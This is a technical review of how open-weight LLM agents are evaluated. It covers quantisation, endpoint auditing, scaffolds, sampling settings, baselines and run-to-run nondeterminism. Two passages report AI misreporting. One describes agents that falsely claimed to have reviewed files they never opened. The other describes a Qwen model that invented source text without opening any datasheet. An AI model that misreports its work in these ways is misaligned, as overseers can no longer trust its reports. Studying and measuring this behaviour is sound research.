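Rounding is unlikely to make a model better at office work, so these gains probably reflect some other difference between the runs, such as the software version. The results are still good evidence against a large loss from FP8. However, Meta's FP8 copy of Llama 4 Maverick did worse than the original, and Roig warns that the effect may depend on who made the copy and how.

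### Four-bit agents

Four-bit weights can damage an agent's work without lowering its score. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6 models on the retail and telecom domains of τ²-bench in 16-, 8- and 4-bit formats. They ran each domain's 114 tasks four times and kept the simulated customer at 16 bits. The 4-bit weights did not significantly change the final score in any of the ten combinations of model and domain.

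The tool calls of Gemma 4 31B on telecom tasks changed a great deal:

| Gemma 4 31B, telecom | 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 66.7% | 65.4% |
| Calls to tools the agent doesn't have | 19.5% | 38.3% |
| Failed tool calls per conversation | 1.45 | 3.64 |
| Conversations ended by too many errors (of 456) | 5 | 46 |

Nearly all the invalid calls were for tools that only the customer could use, such as one that switches airplane mode on a phone. The 16-bit model also made this mistake, but less often than the 4-bit model. Only 3 of the 4-bit model's 1,646 invalid calls were for a tool that the 16-bit model had never tried to use. This fits the idea that rounding changes the model's choice when its options are nearly tied.

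The score hardly moved because τ²-bench lets an agent make ten failed calls before ending the conversation. After at least one failed call, both versions recovered 55% of the time. When Jang and colleagues rescored the logs, counting only successes with at most two failed calls, the gap between the versions grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points. This estimate comes from finished conversations, and an agent with an actual limit of two might behave differently.

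Qwen 3.6 27B called a missing tool in 0.38% of calls at 16 bits and 0.47% at 4 bits. Gemma 4 26B-A4B started at 19.3%, about the same as the 31B model, but its rise to 23.1% wasn't significant. A high error rate at full precision is therefore a warning that quantisation may increase these errors, but not a reliable predictor. Eight-bit weights didn't significantly increase them in any of the telecom tests. The 4-bit copies of Gemma and Qwen also used different group sizes, so the quantisation method could explain part of the difference between the families.

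Quantisation can also change how much a new method seems to help. Jang and colleagues added a prompt that reminded the agent of its tools after each failed call. This reminder raised the 4-bit Gemma model's score by 5.9 points, to 71.3%. The 16-bit model gained only about 2 points, which could be chance. Testing this method only on a 4-bit baseline would partly measure how well it repairs the effects of quantisation.

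Other studies also found that quantisation often has little effect on the final score. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) compared BF16 and 4-bit versions of three Qwen 3.5 models and found no clear difference between the two versions of any model. The 9B model scored 80.0% at 4-bit and 81.3% at BF16. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that 4-bit quantisation can leave a coding agent's accuracy unchanged while altering how it uses tools and how it fails.

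The losses may be larger on more realistic tasks. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* cites a 2025 study by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit models lost 1% to 3% on tool use and planning workflows but 10% to 15% on real-world applications. Going below 4 bits is even riskier. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested three models on tool use in Polish and found that performance collapsed below 3 bits.

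The effect of quantisation on a model's score can reverse when the prompt changes. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 20 tasks in which a tool failed once and then worked. On the tasks that both versions of Qwen could solve when the tool did not fail, the 8-bit version did 35 points better than the 4-bit version with one prompt and 50 points worse with another.

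The scoring rules mattered just as much. With one short prompt, the 8-bit Llama model led the 4-bit version by 28.3 points when the software accepted an answer such as "200.0 * 0.5". When Hu rescored the same logs and required a plain number, the 8-bit version trailed by 15 points. It had submitted a calculation instead of a number in 30 of its 38 successful runs with a fault, compared with 3 of 20 for the 4-bit version. A study with one prompt and one scoring rule could therefore have concluded that either format was better.

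These models are relatives of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3, and even the two Gemma 4 models reacted differently from each other. A paper that uses a 4-bit copy of Gemma 3 27B should therefore compare it with the 16-bit version on a sample of the paper's own tasks. Counting failed tool calls as well as completed tasks would make damage easier to see.

### Testing an endpoint against the released weights

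If a provider doesn't disclose its numerical format, users can compare the text it returns with text generated from the official weights. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests statistically whether the two sets of samples come from the same distribution.

In their main version, the auditor takes the opening words of 25 Wikipedia passages and asks the provider's endpoint to continue each one about ten times. The auditor then does the same with the downloaded weights, using the same temperature. For each pair of continuations of the same passage, the test counts the positions where the characters match, and it combines the averages:

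distance = similarity within the endpoint's texts + similarity within the reference texts − 2 × similarity between the two sets

If two texts from the same source match at 60 positions on average, but two texts from different sources match at only 50, the distance is 60 + 60 − 2 × 50 = 20. For identical models, it should be close to zero. To check whether a distance could be due to chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the texts between the two sets and recalculates it. If few of the shuffled distances are as large as the real one, the endpoint probably differs from the reference.

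In simulations with known changes, such as quantisation and watermarking, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints for Llama 3 and 3.1 models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from Meta's weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test, and Perplexity failed every one.

A flagged endpoint isn't necessarily worse. On a coding test, the distance between two endpoints' outputs explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy. The method can also compare an endpoint's current output with its earlier output, so a team without a local copy could use it to check whether a provider has changed the model during a study.

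*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of paid requests. The test sends each of 100 ordinary prompts to the endpoint once and generates 100 replies to each prompt locally. It scores every reply by how unexpected its tokens are under the local model, then ranks the endpoint's reply among the local ones. If the models are the same, the endpoint's reply is equally likely to take any rank from 1st to 101st. Too many replies near one end suggest a different model.

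This test detected 4-bit copies much more often than 8-bit ones. Zhu and colleagues averaged its detection rate over different shares of requests going to the quantised copy, from none to all. For Llama 3.2 3B, the average was 64% with the 4-bit copy and 13% with the 8-bit copy. For Gemma 2 9B, it was 39% and 5%, the latter no better than the false-alarm rate.

Harmless differences can trigger false alarms. Gao's test flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service every time because the service removed the space at the start of each reply. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the detection rate fell to 21%. The rank-based test hadn't flagged the model even before that change.

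Simpler checks work poorly. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on 10,000 texts per model version, but the classifiers did no better than guessing at telling 8-bit models from the originals. Asking a model to identify itself revealed its family at best. Cai and colleagues also found that Gao's test rarely detected quantisation in smaller models. Token probabilities are stronger evidence than text, but in March 2025 several providers, including Amazon Bedrock and Nebius, didn't return them.

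Newer methods are more sensitive and need less from the provider. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, which prompts endpoints for random numbers or short random strings because each model's answers are biased in a different way. IRIS first samples a trusted endpoint and likely substitutes, then calculates how many requests the audit needs. When a different model answered 30% of requests, IRIS detected the substitution 85% of the time on the pairs of models it could distinguish well, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%.

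IRIS also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that listed the same model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to differences in quantisation and in the low-level software that runs the calculations. So two providers that list the same model usually don't serve exactly the same thing, although many of these differences may be too small to matter for a benchmark.

| Method | Requests to the endpoint | What else it needs | Main weakness |
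|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | About 200–250 | The same number of replies from reference weights | Sensitive to formatting |
| Zhu and colleagues | 100 | 10,000 local replies and the local model's token rankings | Misses most 8-bit copies |
| Zhang and colleagues | Calculated for each audit | Samples from a trusted endpoint and possible substitutes | Flags differences that may not affect scores |

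The tests by Gao and Zhu use no tools and replies of at most a few hundred tokens. An endpoint with the correct weights could pass them and still cut off long answers, ignore the reasoning setting or damage tool calls. Passing an audit is useful evidence about the weights, but a team running an agent study still needs to inspect complete runs.

A direct comparison of task scores covers all these faults but takes many more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in score from 50% to 40%, a team would need nearly 400 independent runs on each copy. Running the same tasks on both would reduce this number somewhat.

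### Using two providers and reporting both

Teams that can't host a model can at least measure how much the provider affects their results. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, studied whether agents claim to have read files they never opened. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B through two OpenRouter providers each, with 50 runs per provider.

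They fixed the provider for each run and turned off automatic switching. Otherwise OpenRouter could have sent steps of one task to different providers, and no one could have attributed the result to a single provider. The logs showed that no run had mixed providers.

| Model and provider | Runs in which the agent opened every file | Runs with a false claim of a complete review | Planted defects missed |
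|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Baidu | 14 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 61% |
| DeepSeek, Novita | 19 of 50 | 19 of 50 | 42% |
| Qwen, Alibaba | 19 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 42% |
| Qwen, Novita | 24 of 50 | 17 of 50 | 38% |

Smyth and colleagues describe the combined results as a "fixed provider mixture" rather than a clean measurement of each model. DeepSeek's 19-point gap in missed defects is large enough to matter, but it is less certain than if each check were independent, because several defects came from the same runs. Qwen's 4-point gap could easily be due to chance.

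Reporting each provider separately lets readers see whether a finding depends on the host. If a new agent beats its baseline on two providers, a fault at one of them is less likely to explain the result. Agreement doesn't prove that either provider is right, since both may use the same faulty version of vLLM. Using the developer's own API as one of the two gives a better reference, unless the developer has added software that outside users can't run. A paper should also give the dates, number format, token limits and share of failed requests for each provider, because an endpoint may change or disappear.

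### Whether hosting faults exaggerate the gap with closed models

Faulty hosting could make open-weight models look further behind closed models than they are. A closed model usually runs on its developer's own servers or those of an approved partner, while an open-weight model may run on any of a dozen providers of varying skill. Most of the faults Epoch AI found, such as rejected requests and cut-off answers, can only lower a score.

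Evaluators could strengthen this bias because they want to test new models as soon as they come out, when providers make the most mistakes. They may also avoid the developer's own API when a benchmark's questions are secret, since Epoch AI considers these APIs less secure for private data than third-party ones. Open models in private benchmarks would then be more likely to run on faulty copies.

But the size of the bias in published results remains unclear. Careful evaluators repeat failed requests and compare their scores with the developer's. Six of the eleven providers in the first gpt-oss test already had the top score, and Azure and Groq reached it within days. FP8 and even 4-bit weights often barely change benchmark scores, so quantisation alone is unlikely to explain a large gap.

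Closed models can also lose points when an evaluator uses the wrong interface. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer API instead of the standard chat format.

Some gaps are too large for ordinary hosting faults to explain. GPT-5 led Qwen3-32B by 40 percentage points on AgentGym2, about three times the 13 points that gpt-oss lost on AIME because of a hosting fault at Azure. Hosting is a more plausible explanation when the gap is a few points, the open model is new and the paper doesn't name the provider.

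## Scaffolds, sampling and thinking settings

Even with the right weights and a working server, an evaluator still has to choose a scaffold, a temperature, a thinking setting and limits on run length. To make a comparison fair, the evaluator can give every model the same set-up, or give each model the best set-up that a competent user could reasonably find for it. The two approaches can produce different rankings of the same models, and they support different claims.

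### Two standards of fairness

In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) runs every model in Terminus-2, a scaffold that works only through a command line. Results like these can show that one model beats another in that scaffold. Measuring what a model can do requires a scaffold that suits it, because a low score in an unsuitable one is weak evidence about the model's limits. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for measuring the frontier.

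| | Same set-up for every model | Best reasonable set-up for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Claims it supports | How models rank in that set-up | What each model can do when used well |
| Main risk | The set-up suits some models better than others | The evaluator tunes on the test, or tunes one model harder than another |
| What readers need to know | Whether the ranking holds in a second scaffold | How many set-ups the evaluator tried for each model, and on which tasks |

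Many evaluations mix the two. Vals AI gives every model the same tools but uses each provider's default settings and the highest possible token limit. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), which trains coding agents, runs its Qwen and Gemma 4 baselines with the highest reasoning effort and the longest context they support. It uses the same scaffold for all of them on each benchmark, Terminus-2 for Terminal-Bench and Anthropic's Claude Code for SWE-bench Verified. This is a reasonable compromise, although Anthropic built Claude Code around its own models, so it may not suit Gemma or Qwen.

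*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) points out that using the same scaffold for every model can give some models a hidden advantage, because developers optimise their models for some scaffolds more than others. DeepSeek R1-0528 solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with Epoch AI's tools, but DeepSeek reported 57.6% with Agentless, a scaffold that takes the model through a fixed sequence of steps. Brand and Denain also found that some models often couldn't call the tools in Epoch AI's set-up, so their runs failed.

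Epoch AI now gives every model two kinds of editing tool, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's, partly because other developers often adopt these styles. This helps models trained on either style, but it may help Gemma 3 less because Google never settled on a single format for the model's tool calls.

Under the other standard, an evaluator may pick a set-up because it happened to score well on the test. If someone tries ten equally good prompts on the same benchmark and chance moves each score with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical of SWE-bench Verified, the best score will be about 2.3 points too high on average. An evaluator who reports that best score for a new agent but runs the baseline only once will tend to show a small improvement even if the agent is no better. Choosing the set-up on separate tasks, with the same number of tries for each model, avoids this.

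### One fine-tuned model in four conditions

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much the scaffold and temperature matter for Qwen3-32B, one of the most common baselines. It also tested DeepSWE-preview, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-32B, and Devstral-2, a 123-billion-parameter coding model from Mistral.

Bjarnason and colleagues ran each model in two scaffolds. They wrote the simpler one, nano-agent, to be sure that no developer had trained a model in it. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview's developers used it for training. The team ran each model at temperature 0 and at the temperature its developer recommends (0.6 for Qwen3-32B, 1.0 for DeepSWE-preview and 0.2 for Devstral-2). They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, or 60,000 attempts in total. The table gives the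 average percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | nano-agent, recommended | nano-agent, 0 | R2E-Gym, recommended | R2E-Gym, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16.4 | 16.4 | 23.9 | 22.3 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4 | 20.4 | 34.4 | 19.2 |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5 | 63.8 | 34.9 | 35.4 |
| DeepSWE-preview's lead over Qwen3-32B | 15.0 | 4.0 | 10.5 | −3.1 |

At the recommended temperatures, Devstral-2 leads DeepSWE-preview by 32 points in nano-agent and by half a point in R2E-Gym. Someone who tested only in R2E-Gym could have concluded that DeepSWE-preview, a 32B model, performs about as well as Devstral-2, which is almost four times its size.

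The nano-agent scaffold also allows up to 500 tool calls per run, while R2E-Gym allows 100. This difference is unlikely to explain the whole drop, since the average run in the study made only about 31 calls, but Devstral-2 may have needed more than average. A poor match between the model and R2E-Gym's tools is another possible cause.

The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B outperforms the original as a coding agent in three of the four conditions. In R2E-Gym at temperature 0, the original scores 3.1 points higher. With ten runs of each model, that gap is about four times its standard error, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain it.

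The reversal doesn't refute the claim for normal use, because DeepSWE-preview wins clearly in both scaffolds at 1.0, the temperature its developers recommend. But it does show that the fine-tuned model isn't better at every setting. In R2E-Gym, moving from the recommended temperature to 0 lowers DeepSWE-preview's score by 15.2 points and Qwen3-32B's by only 1.6. Running every model at temperature 0, though seemingly fair, removes the whole benefit of the training here.

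Familiarity with R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview's training scaffold, can't account for most of the model's gain over Qwen3-32B. At the recommended temperatures, its lead is larger in nano-agent, which was new to both models, than in R2E-Gym. The choice of scaffold still affects the baseline, because Qwen3-32B scores 7.5 points higher in R2E-Gym than in nano-agent. Comparing DeepSWE-preview's R2E-Gym score with a published nano-agent score for Qwen3-32B would increase the lead from 10.5 points, with both models in R2E-Gym, to 18.

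### How far the scaffold moves other models

The choice of scaffold often has a large effect on SWE-bench Verified scores. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Epoch AI also warns that weaker models are especially sensitive to the scaffold, which would make it a bigger concern for Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 than for GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking.

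*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examines submissions to the SWE-bench leaderboard. For models submitted with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores is 15.6 points; for scaffolds submitted with several models, the median gap between the best and worst model is 12.0 points. Teams chose what to submit, so these figures mix the scaffold's effect with each team's skill and effort. Repeat submissions of the same scaffold and model on different dates differed by a median of 5.4 points, and one combination scored 198, 277 and 314 out of 500. Papers should therefore report the scaffold's version as well as the model's.

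Scaffolds also affect scores outside coding. GAIA is a set of questions that require an assistant to search, read files and reason. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) found that one Claude Opus model got 84% of mid-level questions right in its best scaffold and 56% in its worst. The size of the effect differed between models, so evaluators can't correct for an unfamiliar scaffold by adding a fixed number of points.

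Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the scaffold often matters more than the model when the models are of similar ability. They tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with two runs per combination. The minimal scaffold had no retries or checks. The improved one compressed the context and retried failed tool calls, and the full one added self-checks and the ability to return to an earlier state.

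| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Zhang and colleagues found that the variance in scores was, on average, 7.8 times as large between scaffolds as between models. The ratio is this high largely because they picked models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and scaffolds that ranged from bare to elaborate. They don't claim that it applies elsewhere.

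They also report that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because we would expect 4.5 reversals if a coin toss had decided the order of each pair in each scaffold. In the minimal scaffold, GLM-5.1 leads Kimi K2.6 by only one successful run out of 200. The gain of 8.5 to 13 points from the minimal to the full scaffold is much more convincing, because all three models show it.

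*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that the order of agents roughly held under new scaffolds on all eight benchmarks it studied. One reason it gives is that a scaffold can rarely lift a weak model above a much stronger one on a hard benchmark. This fits Zhang's results if most reversals happen between models with similar scores. But Devstral-2's 32-point lead almost vanished in R2E-Gym, so even a large lead may not hold when one of the scaffolds suits a model badly.

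How much scaffolds agree on model rankings depends on the benchmark. On a scale where 1 means full agreement, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, and 0.15 for the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost 0 to 0.58. The paper advises anyone making claims about a model to test it in several scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues suggest a minimum of two models in two scaffolds, which would be easier to run than a full grid for a team comparing a fine-tuned model with Qwen3-32B.

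### When the same setting has different effects

Using the same software doesn't guarantee that models are tested under the same conditions. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, Ye and Lin (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3.6-27B on finding values in datasheets, the documents that list an electronic component's properties. All three models had the same loop, tools, prompts and limit of 30 turns, but Claude and Qwen used an interface with Anthropic's message format, while GPT-5.1 used OpenAI's own. Ye and Lin allowed this difference because a format designed for one model can distort another's behaviour. In an earlier configuration, GPT-5.1's reasoning had disappeared from the conversation without an error message.

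A more serious problem came from a setting that required answers in a fixed structure. With Claude, the setting applied only to the final answer, but the server running Qwen applied it from the first token, which made tool calls impossible. Qwen answered without opening a single datasheet and invented the source text for its answers. The values were correct, so checking accuracy alone would have passed every answer. Ye and Lin discovered the fault from the tool-call log and moved the structured answer into a separate tool.

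After this fix, Claude and GPT-5.1 found all 25 values in each of three runs. Qwen found 23, 19 and 15 with reasoning on, and 25, 24 and 24 with it off. Ye and Lin attribute the failures to a known problem between vLLM and Qwen's reasoning mode. Comparing all three models with reasoning on would therefore make Qwen look unreliable because of its server. The reasoning settings weren't equal anyway, since Claude and GPT-5.1 ran at medium effort and Qwen's server offered only on or off.

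### Official sampling advice

Qwen publishes separate sampling settings for Qwen3's thinking and non-thinking modes, and Groq's *Qwen3 32B* page repeats them. For Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3, the nearest equivalent is the file of default generation settings in each model's repository. Gemma 3's file doesn't set a temperature, so most software uses 1.0.

| Model | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k |
|---|---|---|---|
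| Qwen3, thinking on | 0.6 | 0.95 | 20 |
| Qwen3, thinking off | 0.7 | 0.8 | 20 |
| Gemma 3 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 64 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Not set |

Qwen also tells users not to use greedy decoding, which is used at temperature 0, in thinking mode. NVIDIA's *Qwen3 8B Instruct* page gives the full warning that it can cause "performance degradation and endless repetitions". Many evaluators choose temperature 0 because they expect it to make runs repeatable, but agent runs still vary at that setting.

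Bjarnason and colleagues' results suggest that ignoring the warning and running Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 lowers its SWE-bench Verified score only slightly. It lost no points in nano-agent and 1.6 in R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview, which is fine-tuned from Qwen3-32B, lost much more, while Devstral-2 scored slightly higher at 0 than at its recommended 0.2. Evaluators therefore can't predict how temperature 0 will affect a fine-tuned model from how it affects the parent model.

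Using each model's recommended temperature is usually fairer than using one temperature for all, even when the models share a scaffold. Temperature rescales a model's probabilities, so a setting of 0.6 can make one model's output nearly predictable and leave another's quite varied. But the official advice isn't always clear. In *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, PhilippeEiffel points out that the model card for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gives two sets of values for the same mode, so a paper that reports only "recommended settings" could mean either a top-p of 0.95 with a top-k of 20 or a top-p of 1.0 with a top-k of 40.

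### Thinking modes and budgets

Turning thinking on raised the original Qwen3 models' scores on Roig's office tasks but lowered the 235B model's scores on customer-service tests, so neither setting is best for every task. Two newer studies found other cases where thinking hurts performance.

*ToolSearcher* (2026) tested how well models pick the right tools from a large collection, using the F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missed choices. Turning thinking on lowered F1 from 0.443 to 0.392 for Qwen3-14B, from 0.423 to 0.388 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.461 to 0.268 for Qwen3.6-27B. The paper suggests that the extra reasoning may lead the search away from what the task needs.

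In *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), agents must fill a shopping basket within a budget and use coupons well. Thinking helped most agents, but Qwen3.6-27B lost more tasks than it gained. With thinking on, its average number of calculator calls fell from 4.21 to 1.19 and it made more arithmetic errors, probably because it tried to do the sums in its reasoning.

Thinking on or off is also too coarse a description, because the limit on thinking tokens can matter more. In *Sanzaru* (2026), teams of agents with different information must agree on how to handle a simulated bomb. Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of 216 episodes with thinking off, 30.6% with thinking capped at 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no cap. The capped version ran out of time less often than the non-thinking one but took slightly more wrong actions. The main model comparison includes only the 20.4% result, although the uncapped version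 would have beaten all but two of the models in it.

A low limit on output tokens can make thinking look harmful when the model has only run out of tokens before finishing. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports that, with a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B answered 87.5% of problems on the mathematics test GSM8K correctly with thinking off and 18.0% with it on. The limit cut off 98.6% of the thinking responses, and the few that finished were all correct. The two modes reached equal accuracy only at 2,048 tokens. An agent needs a usable tool call at every step, not just one final answer, so the same limit could make it fail before it takes any action.

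Evaluators also have to decide how much of its earlier reasoning the model sees. Qwen3's official template removes part of it by default. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that keeping all of it instead improved Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B by about 3 to 5 points on the multi-turn part of BFCL.

### Step and context limits

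Keeping the reasoning uses up the context window, which can reduce the number of steps an agent gets. Bjarnason and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a context of 65,536 tokens in scaffolds that never shorten the conversation. If each tool result takes up 1,000 tokens, a model that writes 100 tokens per step has room for about 59 steps, while one that writes 1,500 has room for about 26. With the same limit, the model that reasons at length gets less than half as many chances to run a test or fix a mistake.

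A limit on steps penalises a model that works in many small steps, but not one that reasons at length. Under a time limit, a slow provider can turn successes into failures. Scores are easiest to compare when the limits are high enough that few runs reach them. Epoch AI now allows 2 million uncached tokens and 20 million cached input tokens per task, and reports that models reach these limits only when something goes wrong, such as getting stuck in a loop.

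Scores also depend on how a scaffold handles runs that reach the token limit. Epoch AI reminds the model of its remaining tokens after every turn and grades whatever changes the model has made when the budget runs out. A scaffold that gives no warning and counts the run as a failure would produce lower scores for the same work. Scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, but it changed all three at once, so the rise doesn't show how much the old limits had lowered scores. Papers should report the share of runs that ended at a limit for both the baseline and the new agent.

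### Poorly configured baselines

Researchers have more reason to improve their own system than the baseline they hope to beat. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) examines seven popular papers that used reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning. Most reported a score for the original model that was well below its score in Qwen's releases or in standardised tests. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when tested properly.

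These papers used reasoning tests rather than agent tasks, and the models at issue included Qwen2.5 but not Qwen3. One reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on 500 mathematics problems after training with random rewards. It scored the original model at about 49%, but a standardised evaluation scored it at about 64%. Measured from the higher baseline, the gain shrinks to about 6 points.

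Chandak and colleagues list ordinary causes for such gaps, including the wrong answer format, poor answer extraction, an unsuitable temperature and a smaller maximum output length. If training mainly adapts a model to a bad set-up, a better set-up could produce the same improvement without training.

However, their comparison uses scores from different test set-ups. A better set-up might also have raised the trained models' scores, and then some or all of the gain would remain. To settle this, researchers would need to run the original and trained models under the same conditions. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release the trained weights and individual answers so that others can check. Their analysis shows that the evidence for the gains was weak, but not that the training methods had no effect.

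Liu and colleagues found a similar problem in tool use. They added a few instructions for multi-turn tasks to BFCL's default system prompt and compared the results with those of their own reinforcement learning:

| Qwen3-4B | BFCL, multi-turn |
|---|---|
| Original model, default prompt | 22.7 |
| Original model, stronger prompt | 37.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 39.4 |

The trained model scores 16.7 points higher than the original model does with the default prompt, but only 2.2 points higher than the original does with the stronger prompt. A few sentences of instructions therefore account for 14.5 of the 16.7 points that a comparison with the default prompt would attribute to training. The fair baseline is the original model with the same prompt that the trained model used.

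The stronger prompt can also distort comparisons with other models. With it, Qwen3-4B averaged 61.0 over single-turn and multi-turn tasks, ahead of GPT-4.1's 57.7. But GPT-4.1's score came from the official leaderboard, where the model was run without the added instructions.

Training did help on ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark, where Liu and colleagues kept the default prompt. Qwen3-4B rose from 65.4 to 77.5, narrowly passing Gemma 3 27B at 76.8. Their first trained model had scored only 66.0, nearly 11 points behind Gemma 3 27B. They then enlarged the training set from about 2,600 examples to 6,000 and trained again. They made no comparable second attempt with Gemma 3 27B, and a different prompt might have raised its score by more than the final 0.7-point gap.

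## Variation between repeated runs

An agent's score may vary between runs even when the weights, server, scaffold and every setting are fixed. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B ten times in R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature, and its score on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. A researcher who used the lowest run as the baseline and the highest as the result for a new agent would have reported a five-percentage-point gain between identical systems.

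Some of this variation comes from random token sampling, some from rounding in the model's arithmetic, and some from the agent's environment.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't fix the output

Repeated runs can differ even with the temperature set to 0 or the random seed fixed, because the model's probabilities shift slightly between runs. A temperature of 0 removes the random draw of tokens, and a fixed seed (the number that starts the random generator) makes the software repeat the same draws.

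This happens because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. BF16, the usual format for these models, keeps slightly fewer than three digits.

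A graphics processor splits long sums into parts and computes them in parallel threads. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the changing order of additions to the scheduling of these threads. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) disputes this common explanation, because repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same processor gives exactly the same result every time. According to the company, the main cause is batch size. A server processes several requests together, and their number affects how the software splits the sums. The user can't see the other requests, so the changes look random. An evaluation that runs many tasks at once can also cause these changes on a private server.

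The company tested this by asking Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 for 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0. It got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

As with quantisation, rounding matters mainly when the two most probable tokens are nearly tied. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong et al., 2026) found that the top two tokens were within roughly 10% of each other in probability at about 1% of positions. A 10,000-token run would therefore contain about 100 near-ties. Cooper and colleagues also ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 at temperature 0 on three types of graphics processor. Depending on the benchmark, the text differed between at least two processor types for 71% to 100% of problems.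 On a single type of processor, up to 20% of comparisons between repeated runs showed differences.

Repeated runs that produce different text often reach the same answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on an SGLang server, and the answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%). The variation can be larger when a model reasons at length. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 in 12 set-ups that differed in the type of processor, the number of processors and the batch size. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the accuracy of a 7B reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups. The standard deviation was just under 2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which are more closely related to the usual baselines. When the team switched to 32-bit arithmetic, the variation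 on AIME disappeared for all four models.

Results can vary even with a fixed seed. Yuan and colleagues also tested the models at temperature 0.7, averaging 16 attempts per AIME problem. With 32-bit arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B's average was the same in all six set-ups, which suggests that the seed was controlling the sampling. With BF16, the average had a standard deviation of 0.7 points across the set-ups. Once rounding changes one token, the remaining random draws apply to a different text.

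### What batch-invariant inference achieves

Developers can remove the effect of batch size by making the processor add numbers in the same order however many requests it receives. Thinking Machines Lab released "batch-invariant" kernels (small programs that run operations on a graphics processor). With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang based on this work, and vLLM has one too.

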